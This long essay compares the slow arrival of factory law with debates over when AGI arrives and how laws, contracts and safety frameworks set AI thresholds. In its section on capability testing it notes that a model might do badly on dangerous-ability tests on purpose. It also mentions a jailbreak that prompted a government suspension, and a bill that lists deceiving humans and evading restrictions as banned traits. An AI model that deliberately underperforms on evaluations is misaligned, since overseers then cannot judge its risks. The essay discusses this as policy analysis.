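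Large manufacturers helped to invent factory inspection because they wanted to restrain their smaller rivals, while some poor parents and spinners opposed limits on work that brought in money, so people did not divide simply into those who cared and those who profited. People also did not know which remedies would work. In 1802 Parliament had no model for a national inspectorate, and even in 1833 the most passionate reformers were relying on bigger fines. Ogburn allowed for this ignorance, since he thought that societies have to invent institutions just as they invent machines.

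Administration is probably the most neglected cause of delay. Magistrates in 1802 lacked the time and often the will to visit mills. The inspectors of 1833 were too few, and they had no birth certificates to check children's ages. In 2026, the EU lacked technical standards for its AI Act. In each case, legislators had identified a problem and written a rule before anyone was ready to apply it.

### When waiting produced better law

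Delay has sometimes helped. The Berkman Klein Center (2023) considers it fortunate that the EU's slow procedure was still under way when ChatGPT appeared, because Parliament could add rules for general-purpose AI before the AI Act was final. If the EU had finished in 2022, the new law would have had a large gap. The 1833 Act was probably better than a similar law would have been in 1802, because by 1833 it was clear that unpaid visitors and informers did not work.

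Parliament would have known much less about what fails if it had passed no factory Acts before 1833. Innes adds that the 1802 Act mattered as a precedent, because later reformers could argue that Parliament had already accepted responsibility for conditions in factories and only had to decide how far to go. Weak early laws can be useful if legislators come back to them, but such laws can also make people think the problem is solved.

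Waiting also harms people. A child who was nine when the Manchester doctors wrote their report in 1784 was 58 when Parliament created the factory inspectors. A legislature that can amend its laws quickly has less reason to wait for complete knowledge. The Digital Omnibus took about eight months from proposal to entry into force, so the EU could perhaps have amended a finished AI Act to cover general-purpose AI almost as quickly as it amended the draft. So far it has used that speed mainly to postpone obligations, though the Omnibus also added the ban on AI-generated sexual images.

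## Whether AI will have a recognisable arrival

Parliament began to regulate factories long before the Industrial Revolution had a common English name. With AI, the name came first. Researchers were already debating whether to call their field "artificial intelligence" at a workshop in 1956. By 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky was predicting that machines would soon be able to joke, fight, grease a car and understand Shakespeare, according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*

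In 1983, according to Fisher and Severini, the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge published the first claim that a technological "singularity" was inevitable. He meant a point at which progress becomes so fast that human life changes beyond recognition. Films even gave dates for the arrival of intelligent machines. Musser recalls in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that the computer HAL in *2001: A Space Odyssey* began operating on 12 January 1992, and that Skynet in the *Terminator* films became a new form of intelligence on 29 August 1997.

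The physicist Mark Gubrud used the term "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 article about military technology, but almost nobody noticed. A few years later, Shane Legg, who went on to co-found the AI laboratory DeepMind, suggested the same term to a group of researchers. They learned of Gubrud's article only in about 2005, according to *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu.

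People are therefore unlikely to overlook AGI for lack of the concept, as Darwin overlooked the effects of glaciers. They are more likely to hear too many announcements that it has arrived. Kapoor and Narayanan point out in *AGI is not a milestone* that AI companies have enormous incentives to declare that they have built AGI, because investors may have valued them partly on that promise. Arkwright's investors, by contrast, were interested in producing yarn and would have gained little from announcing a new age.

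An arrival moment would be a datable event that most informed observers accept at the time as the start of AGI. Several candidates have already passed without that acceptance.

### The Turing test

The oldest candidate for a recognisable arrival is a machine passing the test that the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, where a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In 2011 the writer Brian Christian expected the year computers first passed it to be "a historic, epochal one".

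That year was probably 2025. For *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) recruited 126 psychology students and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each judge held two conversations side by side for up to five minutes, one with another participant and one with a machine, and then decided which was human. Some of the language models received only a short instruction to pass as human. Others were also told to play an introverted 19-year-old who liked video games and used slang. To check that the judges were paying attention, the researchers included ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s.

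Over 1,023 games, judges picked the machine as the human this often:

| Machine | Students | Prolific | Both groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

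A judge who guessed at random would pick the machine as the human half of the time. Judges picked GPT-4.5 with the persona much more often than that, so they took it for a human more often than the real people. Without the persona, it clearly failed with the students.

Even passing the Turing test has no single date, because the test has easier and harder versions. In 2024, Jones and Bergen reported that people took GPT-4 for a human 54% of the time in an easier version, where they had only one conversation to judge. Someone who prefers a harder version, with longer conversations or expert judges, could say that no machine has passed yet.

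The result also showed less about intelligence than Turing had hoped. Judges mostly made small talk, and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only about 12% of games. Not knowing something was one of the more reliable signs that a witness was human. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test directly measures how humanlike a machine is, which is only loosely related to its intelligence. No law or company plan seems to have changed because a machine passed.

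### Whether o3 was AGI

Soon afterwards OpenAI released o3, a model trained to search the web and use other software while working through a problem. The economist Tyler Cowen said that if people know AGI when they see it, he had seen it. The commentator Ethan Mollick called o3 a "jagged AGI" because it was very good at some tasks and poor at others.

Some of the excitement came from o3's high score on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from examples of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. The computer scientist Ben Recht objected that there was nothing general about puzzles "so specific and weird". José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist in Valencia, pointed out that earlier language models could solve similar puzzles if someone described the grids in words, so o3 may mainly have been better at reading the pictures. o3 was also expensive, at about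 $30 per puzzle in an efficient setting and up to $3,000 in another, according to Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*.

Kapoor and Narayanan have a plausible explanation for why people who had used the same model disagreed so much. They suspect each was thinking of a different kind of work. A researcher who wanted help with reading could use o3 straight away, but somebody who wanted a machine to book travel without supervision could not. Similarly, the Manchester doctor and the Norfolk farmer could each accurately describe a different part of the economy.

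### The claims of 2026

In February 2026, Chen, Belkin and colleagues made a more careful claim in *Nature*. Their paper, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, concluded that, by reasonable standards, "we have artificial systems that are generally intelligent" (quoted in Daily Nous, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*). Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes their three tiers of evidence. The lowest requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The next requires work such as gold-medal performance in academic olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields. The highest requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which few humans achieve. Chen, Belkin and colleagues argued that current models met the lower two tiers, and that this was enough because we don't require people to make revolutionary discoveries before calling them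 intelligent.

The argument is persuasive if general intelligence means roughly what people test for in one another. But it also assumes that general intelligence doesn't require some abilities that people have and these models lack, such as steadily learning from experience. Joscha Bach, an AGI researcher quoted by Musser, would disagree. He thinks a truly intelligent system would learn from far less reading than a human does, whereas current models need most of the internet.

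The most public claim came on 3 September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Its president, Greg Brockman, ended a briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). He personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) reports that he also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept". In an interview recorded before the launch, he said the model that crossed most people's threshold for AGI might be Astra, its predecessor or its successor (Bu, *OpenAI总裁：Astra是首个"在10万块GPU上训练的模型"*).

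Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, then said plainly that "AGI has arrived". In AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), a group of specialists replied that neither Huang nor Brockman had named a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists. Astra's results also varied a lot with the conditions:

- On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, it scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning from one step to the next.
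- According to Huxiu, it could work alone for about 12 hours if one accepted a 50% chance of success, but for only 70 minutes if one wanted 80%.

It was also unclear which system people should judge. Within days of these claims, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, as Live Science reported in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026). According to AGI Society, a stronger internal model had found the proof, and Astra had only helped formalise and check it.

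The claimed dates now cover more than three years:

| Who | When AGI had arrived | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig | By 2023 | Language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do |
| Tyler Cowen | 2025, with o3 | He knew it when he saw it |
| Chen, Belkin and colleagues | By February 2026 | Two tiers of evidence |
| Greg Brockman | About September 2026 | Personal judgement of recent models |

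The history of industrialisation suggests that AGI could arrive while people still disagree about whether it has. Britain was changing for decades while able people disagreed about what was happening. Huxiu's article takes the disagreement over AGI as proof that it has not arrived, on the grounds that a real arrival would end the argument. But people who use different definitions will disagree whatever the machines can do. The disagreement does show that 3 September 2026 was not an arrival moment, because that requires broad agreement at the time.

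### Scores without a threshold

A fixed scale might settle some of this. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), the source of the test-based definition mentioned earlier, gives each of ten mental abilities 10% of the total and calls 100% AGI. Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of AI companies, and Erik Brynjolfsson, one of the economists behind the productivity J-curve, are both co-authors, so people with quite different expectations of AI can agree on a definition.

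Most of the rise from GPT-4's 27% to GPT-5's 57% came from mathematics, auditory processing and on-the-spot reasoning, where GPT-5 gained six or seven points in each. But both models scored zero for storing new long-term memories. A model could master the other nine abilities and stay at 90% until it gained this one, so a straight line through the two totals, which would reach 100% within a few years, would be a poor forecast.

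*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits this approach with taking its ten abilities from an existing psychological theory. A company therefore cannot drop the abilities its model lacks without openly changing the definition. The paper also notes that the approach leaves unclear whether a system qualifies if it can do everything when prompted but never acts on its own initiative.

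However, Hendrycks and colleagues do not offer their score as a predictor of automation or economic effects. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) is closer to such a predictor. It measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent did so on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. In November 2026, the AI company Anthropic reported 41.3% for its Claude Fable 5.2 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

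That is a sixteenfold rise in thirteen months, or a doubling about every three months. It is much faster than anything in the records of steam or electricity, yet no particular score marks the start of AGI. One could draw a line at 50%, because OpenAI's definition refers to "most" valuable work, but freelance projects are a small and unusual part of the economy. GPT-6 Astra scores about 21% in Anthropic's table, so if Brockman is right about Astra, AGI arrived with a model that still failed about four projects in five.

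### The argument that AGI is not a milestone

Kapoor and Narayanan think it is a mistake to look for a moment when AI arrives. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, which was a real milestone because nobody could doubt that it had exploded and its effects were immediate and enormous. They expect AGI to have neither property.

They think AGI is not observable because no level of ability has special significance. To show this, they imagine a much better version of o3 that can always find what it needs online. If asked to play chess, it would download a chess program and beat any human. It would outperform people at a wide range of tasks and so meet some definitions of AGI. But it might be unable to learn a new skill on the job, and would probably fail at much ordinary work.

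Diffusion, the slow spread of a technology through the economy, would also delay the effects. Firms would have to reorganise, as factory owners did for electric motors. Meanwhile, people would move to tasks that machines did not yet do, so the meaning of "most economically valuable work" would keep changing.

Some of the obstacles they mentioned in 2025 have since shrunk. They noted that nobody had yet released a useful agent for booking travel. Fried reports that by September 2026 OpenAI was showing a video in which Astra booked a tennis court while doing other jobs. A company's video is weak evidence of everyday reliability, but together with the Remote Labor Index it suggests at least the technical part of the delay may be shorter than it was for electricity.

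Kapoor and Narayanan also predicted that a company's announcement of AGI would have no practical implications. Brockman's statement that AGI had arrived was a fair test of this, and they were mostly right. AGI no longer triggered anything in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the American government's review of Astra was voluntary and that Europe had no check before release. But a narrower threshold did have practical effects. OpenAI had delayed Astra because it might be able to break into well-protected computer systems, which counts as "critical" under the company's safety rules, and it restricted the strongest of these abilities to trusted testers. Capability thresholds can therefore help people decide what to do when they describe a specific danger.

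Their last claim is that people can identify AGI only in retrospect. A system's effects depend on how people go on to use it, so nobody can know on the day of its release whether it will transform anything. This is close to Danto's argument about the Thirty Years War. Brockman similarly imagined people looking back in a couple of years to ask when AGI was created, and guessed the answer would be "about this time", according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, compares this to calling a phone the start of the smartphone era, which makes sense only once there has been a smartphone era.

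Whether AGI can be recognised only in hindsight depends on how it is defined. If everyone agreed that AGI means scoring 100% on the tests of Hendrycks and colleagues, people could observe the day it arrived, but nothing else would have to happen that day. Kapoor and Narayanan's main point is that no date is likely to be both easy to observe and important, and the record so far supports them.

### Altman's blurred takeoff

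Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also doubts that AGI will have a date, but he expects much faster change. In 2024 he said he no longer thought of AGI as "a moment in time", and that people would probably not agree on the month or even the year it arrived. In June 2025 he wrote in *The Gentle Singularity*, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He added that robots were not yet walking the streets and that most people did not talk to AI all day.

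An event horizon is the boundary of a black hole, beyond which nothing can return. According to physicists, a traveller falling into a very large black hole would notice nothing unusual while crossing it. The metaphor therefore suggests that a change can be irreversible before anybody feels it. Industrialisation may have been like that in the 1780s. But this also makes Altman's claim very hard to test, because we would expect an ordinary day in June 2025 whether he was right or wrong.

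Altman also has an obvious interest in telling people that the change is enormous and comfortable. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, Mowshowitz accuses him of trying to convince readers that everything will be fine when, by default, it will not be. Even if Altman is right that AI will have no clear arrival date, the change may not be gentle.

### The case for a sharp break

The main reason to think that the history of earlier technologies may be a poor guide to AI is that AI systems can do some of the work of AI research. A steam engine could pump water out of the mine that supplied its coal, but it could not design a better steam engine. If AI systems speed up AI research, better systems will arrive sooner and speed it up further.

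The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, published *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November 2026. All the authors expected that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed it down. Before this update, even the author with the earliest forecast had given only a 50% chance of its arriving before 2029. The update also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

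Their main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one laboratory, which is relevant but a narrow basis for such a large revision. Their approach corresponds to a high λ in the rule for updating productivity forecasts, so they will notice a real break sooner than cautious forecasters but will also raise more false alarms.

Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, has given conflicting evidence on whether AI is speeding up its work. In October 2026 it reported no significant speed-up in its progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). But in an interview published on 29 November, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement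 a major factor in its recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

The two statements may be compatible. Kavukcuoglu could have meant only that AI helps to build its successors, which can be true without any change in the overall pace. Something may also have changed in a few weeks, or people may use bolder language in an interview than in a report.

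A simple calculation shows why both sides can find support in the same facts. Suppose AI does a share *s* of research work almost instantly, while the rest takes as long as before. Research then goes faster by a factor of

speed-up = 1 / (1 − *s*)

| Share of the work AI does | Speed-up |
| --- | --- |
| 12% | 1.1 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

Automating the first half of the work only doubles the pace, but going from 90% to 99% multiplies it by ten. A steady rise in automation could therefore look unimpressive for years and then abruptly speed up the work. If the 12% of DeepMind's code changes that needed no person were typical of all its research, the speed-up would be about 14%, which would be hard to see in an index. This estimate is very rough, since AI may also save time on the other 88%.

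The same formula supports the sceptics. If experiments on scarce computers take up 30% of research time and AI cannot shorten them, research can become at most about 3.3 times as fast, however good the AI becomes. Kapoor and Narayanan expect bottlenecks of this kind, including limits on data and money. But they concede that they could be wrong, and that self-improvement might cause some sudden effects and needs an early warning system. They add that either AGI or self-improvement could come first, so waiting for AGI would be a bad way to watch for self-improvement.

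A sharp break might not be recognisable either. It would begin inside a company, possibly with a model that nobody outside had used. Researchers there might know within weeks, while the public saw only a run of unusually good products.

### What each side assumes about history

Fisher and Severini argue that much of this disagreement is about how history unfolds. They call people who expect AI to remake society "transformationalists" and their opponents "skeptics". The two sides differ over how far ahead people can sensibly predict and what shape technological progress takes over the long run.

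Extrapolating from past growth can mislead. In the 1900s, the American historian Henry Adams noticed that coal extraction kept doubling, inferred a general law of acceleration, and predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. The inventor Ray Kurzweil makes a more careful version of the argument. He accepts that each technology eventually levels off, but thinks new ones take over soon enough to keep overall growth exponential, and he extends this pattern back to the Big Bang. Any date for AGI derived from such a curve depends on the assumption that the curve will continue.

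Fisher and Severini think people who call the transformation inevitable have the most to prove. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's claim is easier to defend, because he says only that the transformation is likely if current trends continue and superintelligence is technically possible. Fisher and Severini also warn that belief in inevitability can push companies and governments to race for an early lead.

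The sceptics also make assumptions. Kapoor and Narayanan write that rapid economic effects would be "completely inconsistent with the past and present of AI", and that there is no reason to expect this to change. But the precedents for slow diffusion are a handful of technologies, none of which could do research or help firms adopt it. Electricity took forty years to transform factories largely because buildings and machinery of brick and iron were slow to replace, which is a good reason to expect delays in manufacturing but a much weaker reason to expect them in work that people already do on a computer.

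### Evidence that would separate the views

Because the historical cases do not settle the matter, the most useful evidence will come from AI itself. Some of it should arrive soon.

| What to watch | A gradual change | A sharp break |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Progress for a given amount of computing power | Stays near its trend as AI does more of the research | Speeds up as AI does more of the research |
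| Research work that still needs people | Some of it persists for many years | Shrinks towards nothing |
| Replacement of the best AI researchers | Not by the end of 2027 | Probably during 2027 |

Any search for a break in the trend should hold computing power fixed. DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon scored above the company's trend, but DeepMind attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment. Without that information, an outsider could easily have taken the result for the start of a break.

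The AI Futures Project has made the forecast that is easiest to test. If leading laboratories still depend on their best human researchers in 2028, and nobody has deliberately slowed development, the project will have been too confident. Kapoor and Narayanan's view would take decades to confirm but could be disproved quickly. If AI took over most remote freelance work within three years, with clear effects on jobs and prices, it would be hard to maintain that diffusion always takes decades. That result would also fit Altman's prediction of rapid change without an agreed date. He would be wrong about the lack of an agreed date only if people who now disagree came to accept the same event as AI's arrival.

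One way to get such agreement is to choose the test in advance. Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage have proposed ten very different tasks and said that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality. The public could check such a result more easily than it could check whether AI is speeding up AI research, because the companies hold most of the figures on research and decide which ones to publish.

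## Contracts and laws that depend on an AI threshold

The ten tasks that Marcus and Brundage proposed have no legal force, but for nearly seven years Microsoft and OpenAI had a contract under which the arrival of AGI would have changed who could use OpenAI's technology. AGI was a trigger in that contract, a condition fixed in advance that sets off an action. A trigger also has to be observable, and the two companies never really solved the problem of how to tell when AGI had arrived.

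### The AGI clause

When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI agreed to license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" to it. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, explains that Microsoft's commercial rights would end once OpenAI achieved AGI. The only public definition of AGI was in OpenAI's charter, which described it as outperforming humans at most economically valuable work but gave no test for it.

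According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI. It also stood to gain from declaring that it had. Microsoft, which has invested more than $13 billion in the company since 2019, reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early.

In December 2024, the technology publication The Information reported a more concrete definition from an undisclosed 2023 agreement: OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems had "the ability to generate" the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Accountants can count profits, but the reported wording required only the ability to generate them, so someone would still have had to forecast whether the systems could.

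Profit is also a poor measure of general intelligence. A company could earn $100 billion from advertisements in a mediocre chatbot, while the maker of a machine that could do any job might earn little if competitors sold equivalent machines at cost. The definition makes more sense as protection for investors, because Microsoft would have lost its rights only once OpenAI could pay what it owed.

In October 2025 the companies added an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (OpenAI, 2025). The panel's verdict would have been an event with a clear date. However, TechRadar points out that the announcement covered the panel in a single sentence, and the companies did not explain who would sit on it or what evidence would count. The panel could also act only if OpenAI declared AGI.

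By then, less depended on whether AGI had been reached. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first.

In February 2026 the companies said that the contractual definition of AGI was unchanged. Two months later they agreed on new terms, which OpenAI (2026) announced:

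| | October 2025 | April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI shares revenue with Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, not exclusive |
| Where OpenAI can sell access for software developers | Only on Microsoft's cloud until AGI | On any cloud |

The revenue payments are now "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison takes this to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies, and the technology site The Verge reached the same conclusion.

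### Why the companies dropped it

The two companies gave simplicity and "greater predictability" as reasons for switching from a definition of AGI to dates. But they were also bargaining over many other things, so the switch is not a clean test of whether well-advised companies can define AGI.

In 2025 OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to turn its business into a more conventional for-profit company. *OpenAI has an AGI problem* reports that OpenAI could have lost as much as $10 billion if it had not finished the change by the end of the year. Microsoft was in a strong position, so it obtained rights to models built after AGI and permission to pursue AGI by itself. It also ended up with about 27% of the new company, a stake worth roughly $135 billion, so it would profit from OpenAI's success whatever happened to the licence. In 2026 OpenAI became free to sell everything through Microsoft's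 competitors, and Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of its own revenue.

The history is therefore only moderate evidence that nobody can write AGI into a contract, and better evidence that a vague trigger becomes a bargaining chip. Each side could use the uncertainty about AGI to get something else, and they removed the trigger once they had agreed on terms.

Just over four months after the terms changed, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed journalists to the AGI era at a briefing. His remark made no difference to the payments under the new terms. Under the October 2025 terms, lawyers might have spent months arguing over whether his personal opinion counted as a declaration by OpenAI.

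### Counting computation

Legislators have mostly avoided the word AGI and looked for something easier to measure. The most common choice is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. A good approximation for most language models is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model, and tokens are the pieces of words in its training text. The factor of 6 comes from about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens would need about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations.

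That is just enough to trigger stricter rules under the EU AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" above 10²⁵ operations. The developer has to notify the European Commission within two weeks, and must assess and reduce the model's risks. It can argue that the model is not dangerous. The Commission can also designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk on other grounds, such as its abilities or number of users.

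California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, including those used in later rounds of training. The heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. LawAI, a legal research institute, argued in comments on an earlier California policy report that the special problems of such models come from the models themselves, not from who builds them. If so, the revenue condition is a weakness, because a small company could build a dangerous model and escape those duties. But it also spares small companies a lot of paperwork.

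Compute is especially useful as a threshold because a developer can calculate it before training starts, whereas tests of ability have to wait until there is a model to test. Compute is also hard to dispute, although the developer does the counting and regulators mostly have to rely on its records.

More and more ordinary models will cross a compute threshold as hardware gets cheaper, triggering it too early. It can also be triggered too late, or never, as training methods improve. Suppose a dangerous ability takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations today, and better methods cut the requirement to a third each year. After one year it would take 6.7 × 10²⁵ operations, below California's threshold, and after three years 7.4 × 10²⁴, below the EU's as well. A developer can also make a finished model more capable by letting it work longer on each problem, which adds nothing to the operations counted. Both laws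 allow for this to some extent, since the Commission can change the EU threshold and a California agency must recommend updates every year from 2027.

Accident reports could catch some models that the thresholds miss, but developers also need a clear rule for when to report. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that the Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents, but defines a serious incident only for AI *systems*, the products built around a model. A developer could therefore reasonably be unsure whether it has to report an incident involving its model.

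### Testing for dangerous abilities

AI companies' own safety frameworks use a more direct trigger. Companies test each new model for specified dangerous abilities and must strengthen safeguards if the model has them. SB 53 gives these frameworks some legal force by requiring large developers to publish and follow one. California's compute threshold therefore determines who needs a framework, but each company still chooses the abilities and the cut-offs.

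The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. Self-improvement reaches the "critical" threshold if there is a superhuman AI researcher, or if AI progress is five times as fast as in 2024 for several months. The second condition is fairly easy to measure, but it would confirm a sharp break only several months after the break began. Productivity forecasters face the same trade-off.

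The results of a test also depend heavily on how people run it. If the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles had been a safety test with a threshold of 80%, the choice of software would have determined whether the safeguards applied to GPT-6 Astra. Testers who set up a model badly will underestimate it, and outsiders may find the ability they missed after release. A model might also do badly on purpose.

One response is to act before the evidence is conclusive. In May 2025 Anthropic turned on stricter safeguards for its Claude Opus 4 model because it could no longer rule out that the model would help someone build a biological or chemical weapon, though it had not established that the model could do so. Acting this early is sensible when the safeguards impose fairly little burden, but a total ban would be much harder to justify on the same evidence.

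A larger problem is that the company judges its own product. It can postpone a profitable release, as OpenAI did with Astra, but it can also rewrite its rules. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets it adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. The trigger could therefore fail when competition between companies makes it necessary.

Some legislators want to bring in outside evaluators. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have proposed a law requiring developers to give the US Department of Energy detailed information about a system, including its training data and weights (the values of its parameters), before deploying it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has warned about the dangers of AI for many years, is enthusiastic about the bill in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* because the government would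 learn what it needs to know before it has to act. The evaluations would mainly help Congress write later rules, so the bill is more a way to choose good triggers than a trigger itself.

### Banning precursor traits

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar take a far more drastic approach in their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September 2026. The bill combines several kinds of trigger, with prison sentences of up to 20 years attached. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considers it unlikely to pass Congress.

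The definition of superintelligence in Sanders and Casar's proposed ban changed within three weeks. Their first summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, which many people would call AGI. The bill covers only systems that beat human performance in most domains, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). Sanders and Casar announced their plan on 3 September, the day Brockman said he believed OpenAI had reached AGI. If he was right, the first wording would have outlawed a product that was just going on sale.

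Both versions also cover any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Nobody could safely test that ability in full. *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome (a lawyer's take)* argues that a law defined by the catastrophe it is meant to prevent comes too late, and should instead ban specific earlier steps, as nuclear treaties did.

The bill tries to do this with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) describes as traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six, and any one is enough. Nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that has one. According to Reason and Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the traits include the capacity to:

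- automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development
- get around restrictions to hack into computers
- help people design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceive humans
- modify its own functions

Reason, a libertarian magazine that opposes the bill, objects that current models already have some of these traits. The sponsors seem to agree, since their press release said that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". The evaluation group METR had estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, mostly because of AI's help with research. People could argue about whether doubling the pace "greatly" accelerates research, but the bill also covers systems that merely automate it.

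Deception is an even looser test. On a literal reading, GPT-4.5 would be illegal because it passed the Turing test.

The sponsors could reply that they want to stop current development. That position is coherent, and their bill would also immediately pause work on systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. But then the list of traits does little to separate dangerous models from safe ones. Casar presumably wants it to, since he has said that the bill would not pause all AI and that he is excited about medical breakthroughs. A false alarm would also be much more disruptive under this bill than in Europe, because at 10²⁵ operations the bill would make a developer stop work, whereas European rules require it to assess risks and file documents.

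Prosecutors and courts would decide what counts as a violation, and Reason notes that the criminal penalties cover reckless acts as well as intentional ones. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence, which would supervise the industry, was fully staffed and had written clear rules. A president who disliked AI could prolong the pause for years by leaving posts empty, and one who liked it could end the pause early by hiring quickly and writing weak rules. In November Casar suggested a "skinny bill" aimed only at recursive self-improvement. That bill would need to define the term, which the current bill uses once without defining.

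### The withdrawal of June 2026

The strongest action the American government has taken against specific AI models involved no published threshold. In early June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on AI security. The order told a group led by the National Security Agency to design a framework under which developers would give the government access to models up to thirty days before release, according to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026). Just Security points out that the order called the framework voluntary, created no licensing system and cited no statute that would allow one.

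On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals, "whether inside or outside the United States" (Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026)). Anthropic turned both models off for everyone to make sure it complied. The order restricted users by nationality, which few software companies check. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they now needed to check it (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026)).

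The government cited national security. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* attributes the decision to a report from Amazon about a jailbreak, a way to get around a model's safeguards. It calls the decision "entirely arbitrary" because it was not based on formal testing or an agreed threshold. Officials also used export controls, which Congress did not design for this purpose, and acted after customers were already relying on the models.

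The end of the ban was equally hard to explain. Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* (2026) reports that on 26 June the government let some "trusted" American organisations use Mythos 5 again. Four days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for either model, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 on 1 July. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) says it was unclear what changes or assurances had persuaded officials. Another developer could not have learned from the episode what to avoid, or what to offer if it faced a similar ban.

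This kind of discretion has some advantages. A jailbreak found after release would not change a model's training compute, and the company's own tests had presumably missed it. Officials may also have had secret information, and developers can see from a published threshold exactly how far they can go. If the danger was real, acting within days was better than waiting for a legal definition.

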